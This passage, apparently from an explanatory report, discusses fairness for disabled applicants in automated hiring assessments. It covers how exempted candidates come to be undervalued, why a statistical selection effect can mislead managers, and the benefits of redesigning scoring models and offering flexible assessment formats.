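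If an applicant is exempted from an assessment, a recruiter may overlook them or treat them as a weaker candidate because they have no score. The US Department of Justice advises employers to make sure asking for an accommodation does not hurt an applicant's chances. In practice, employers should move exempted applicants to the next stage with the same status as those who passed, and should not show the people running that stage who was exempt.

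Employers can also misread the later job performance of exempted applicants. Suppose the automated stage selects the top 10% and its scores have a correlation of .24 with job performance. If both follow a bell curve, people who pass will perform about 0.42 standard deviations better, on average, than the whole applicant pool. Exempted applicants who are as able as that pool will therefore look weaker than the people who passed. A manager could easily conclude that the exemption lets in poor candidates, when the gap exists because the exempted group skipped a selection stage.

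### Changing the assessment for everyone

An individual accommodation helps only people who ask for it and get it. In the earlier example with five steps, about a third of affected applicants did. At that rate, if 300 applicants lose points for their facial movements, accommodations would help about 100. Leaving facial features out of the model would remove that penalty for all 300, including those who don't know that software scores their face or don't want to disclose a disability.

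Better questions can also help everyone, as the adapted questions in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers* did. Zhang and colleagues found that raters agreed more when a question targeted the trait they were judging. Agreement on conscientiousness rose from .71 with general questions to .75 with a question about disorganised work, and agreement on honesty and humility rose from .53 to .65.

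A redesign costs more at the start because the vendor has to refit its model and the employer may need new questions and a new cut-off. Luria and colleagues recommend that workers with a wide range of disabilities try an assessment and report any barriers before the employer uses it. The US Department of Justice also advises employers to examine their hiring technology regularly once it is in use. But a change to a ready-made model can serve many employers, while staff have to spend time on each individual request.

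No single format suits everyone. A written format helps a person with severe dysarthria who types well, but not someone whose condition also affects their hands. A live conversation helps an applicant who needs to ask what a question means, but may be harder for someone who needs time to think. Employers should offer a choice of formats and still consider individual requests. Extra time can also help. For example, someone with dysarthria who types slowly may need both a written format and twice as long to complete it.
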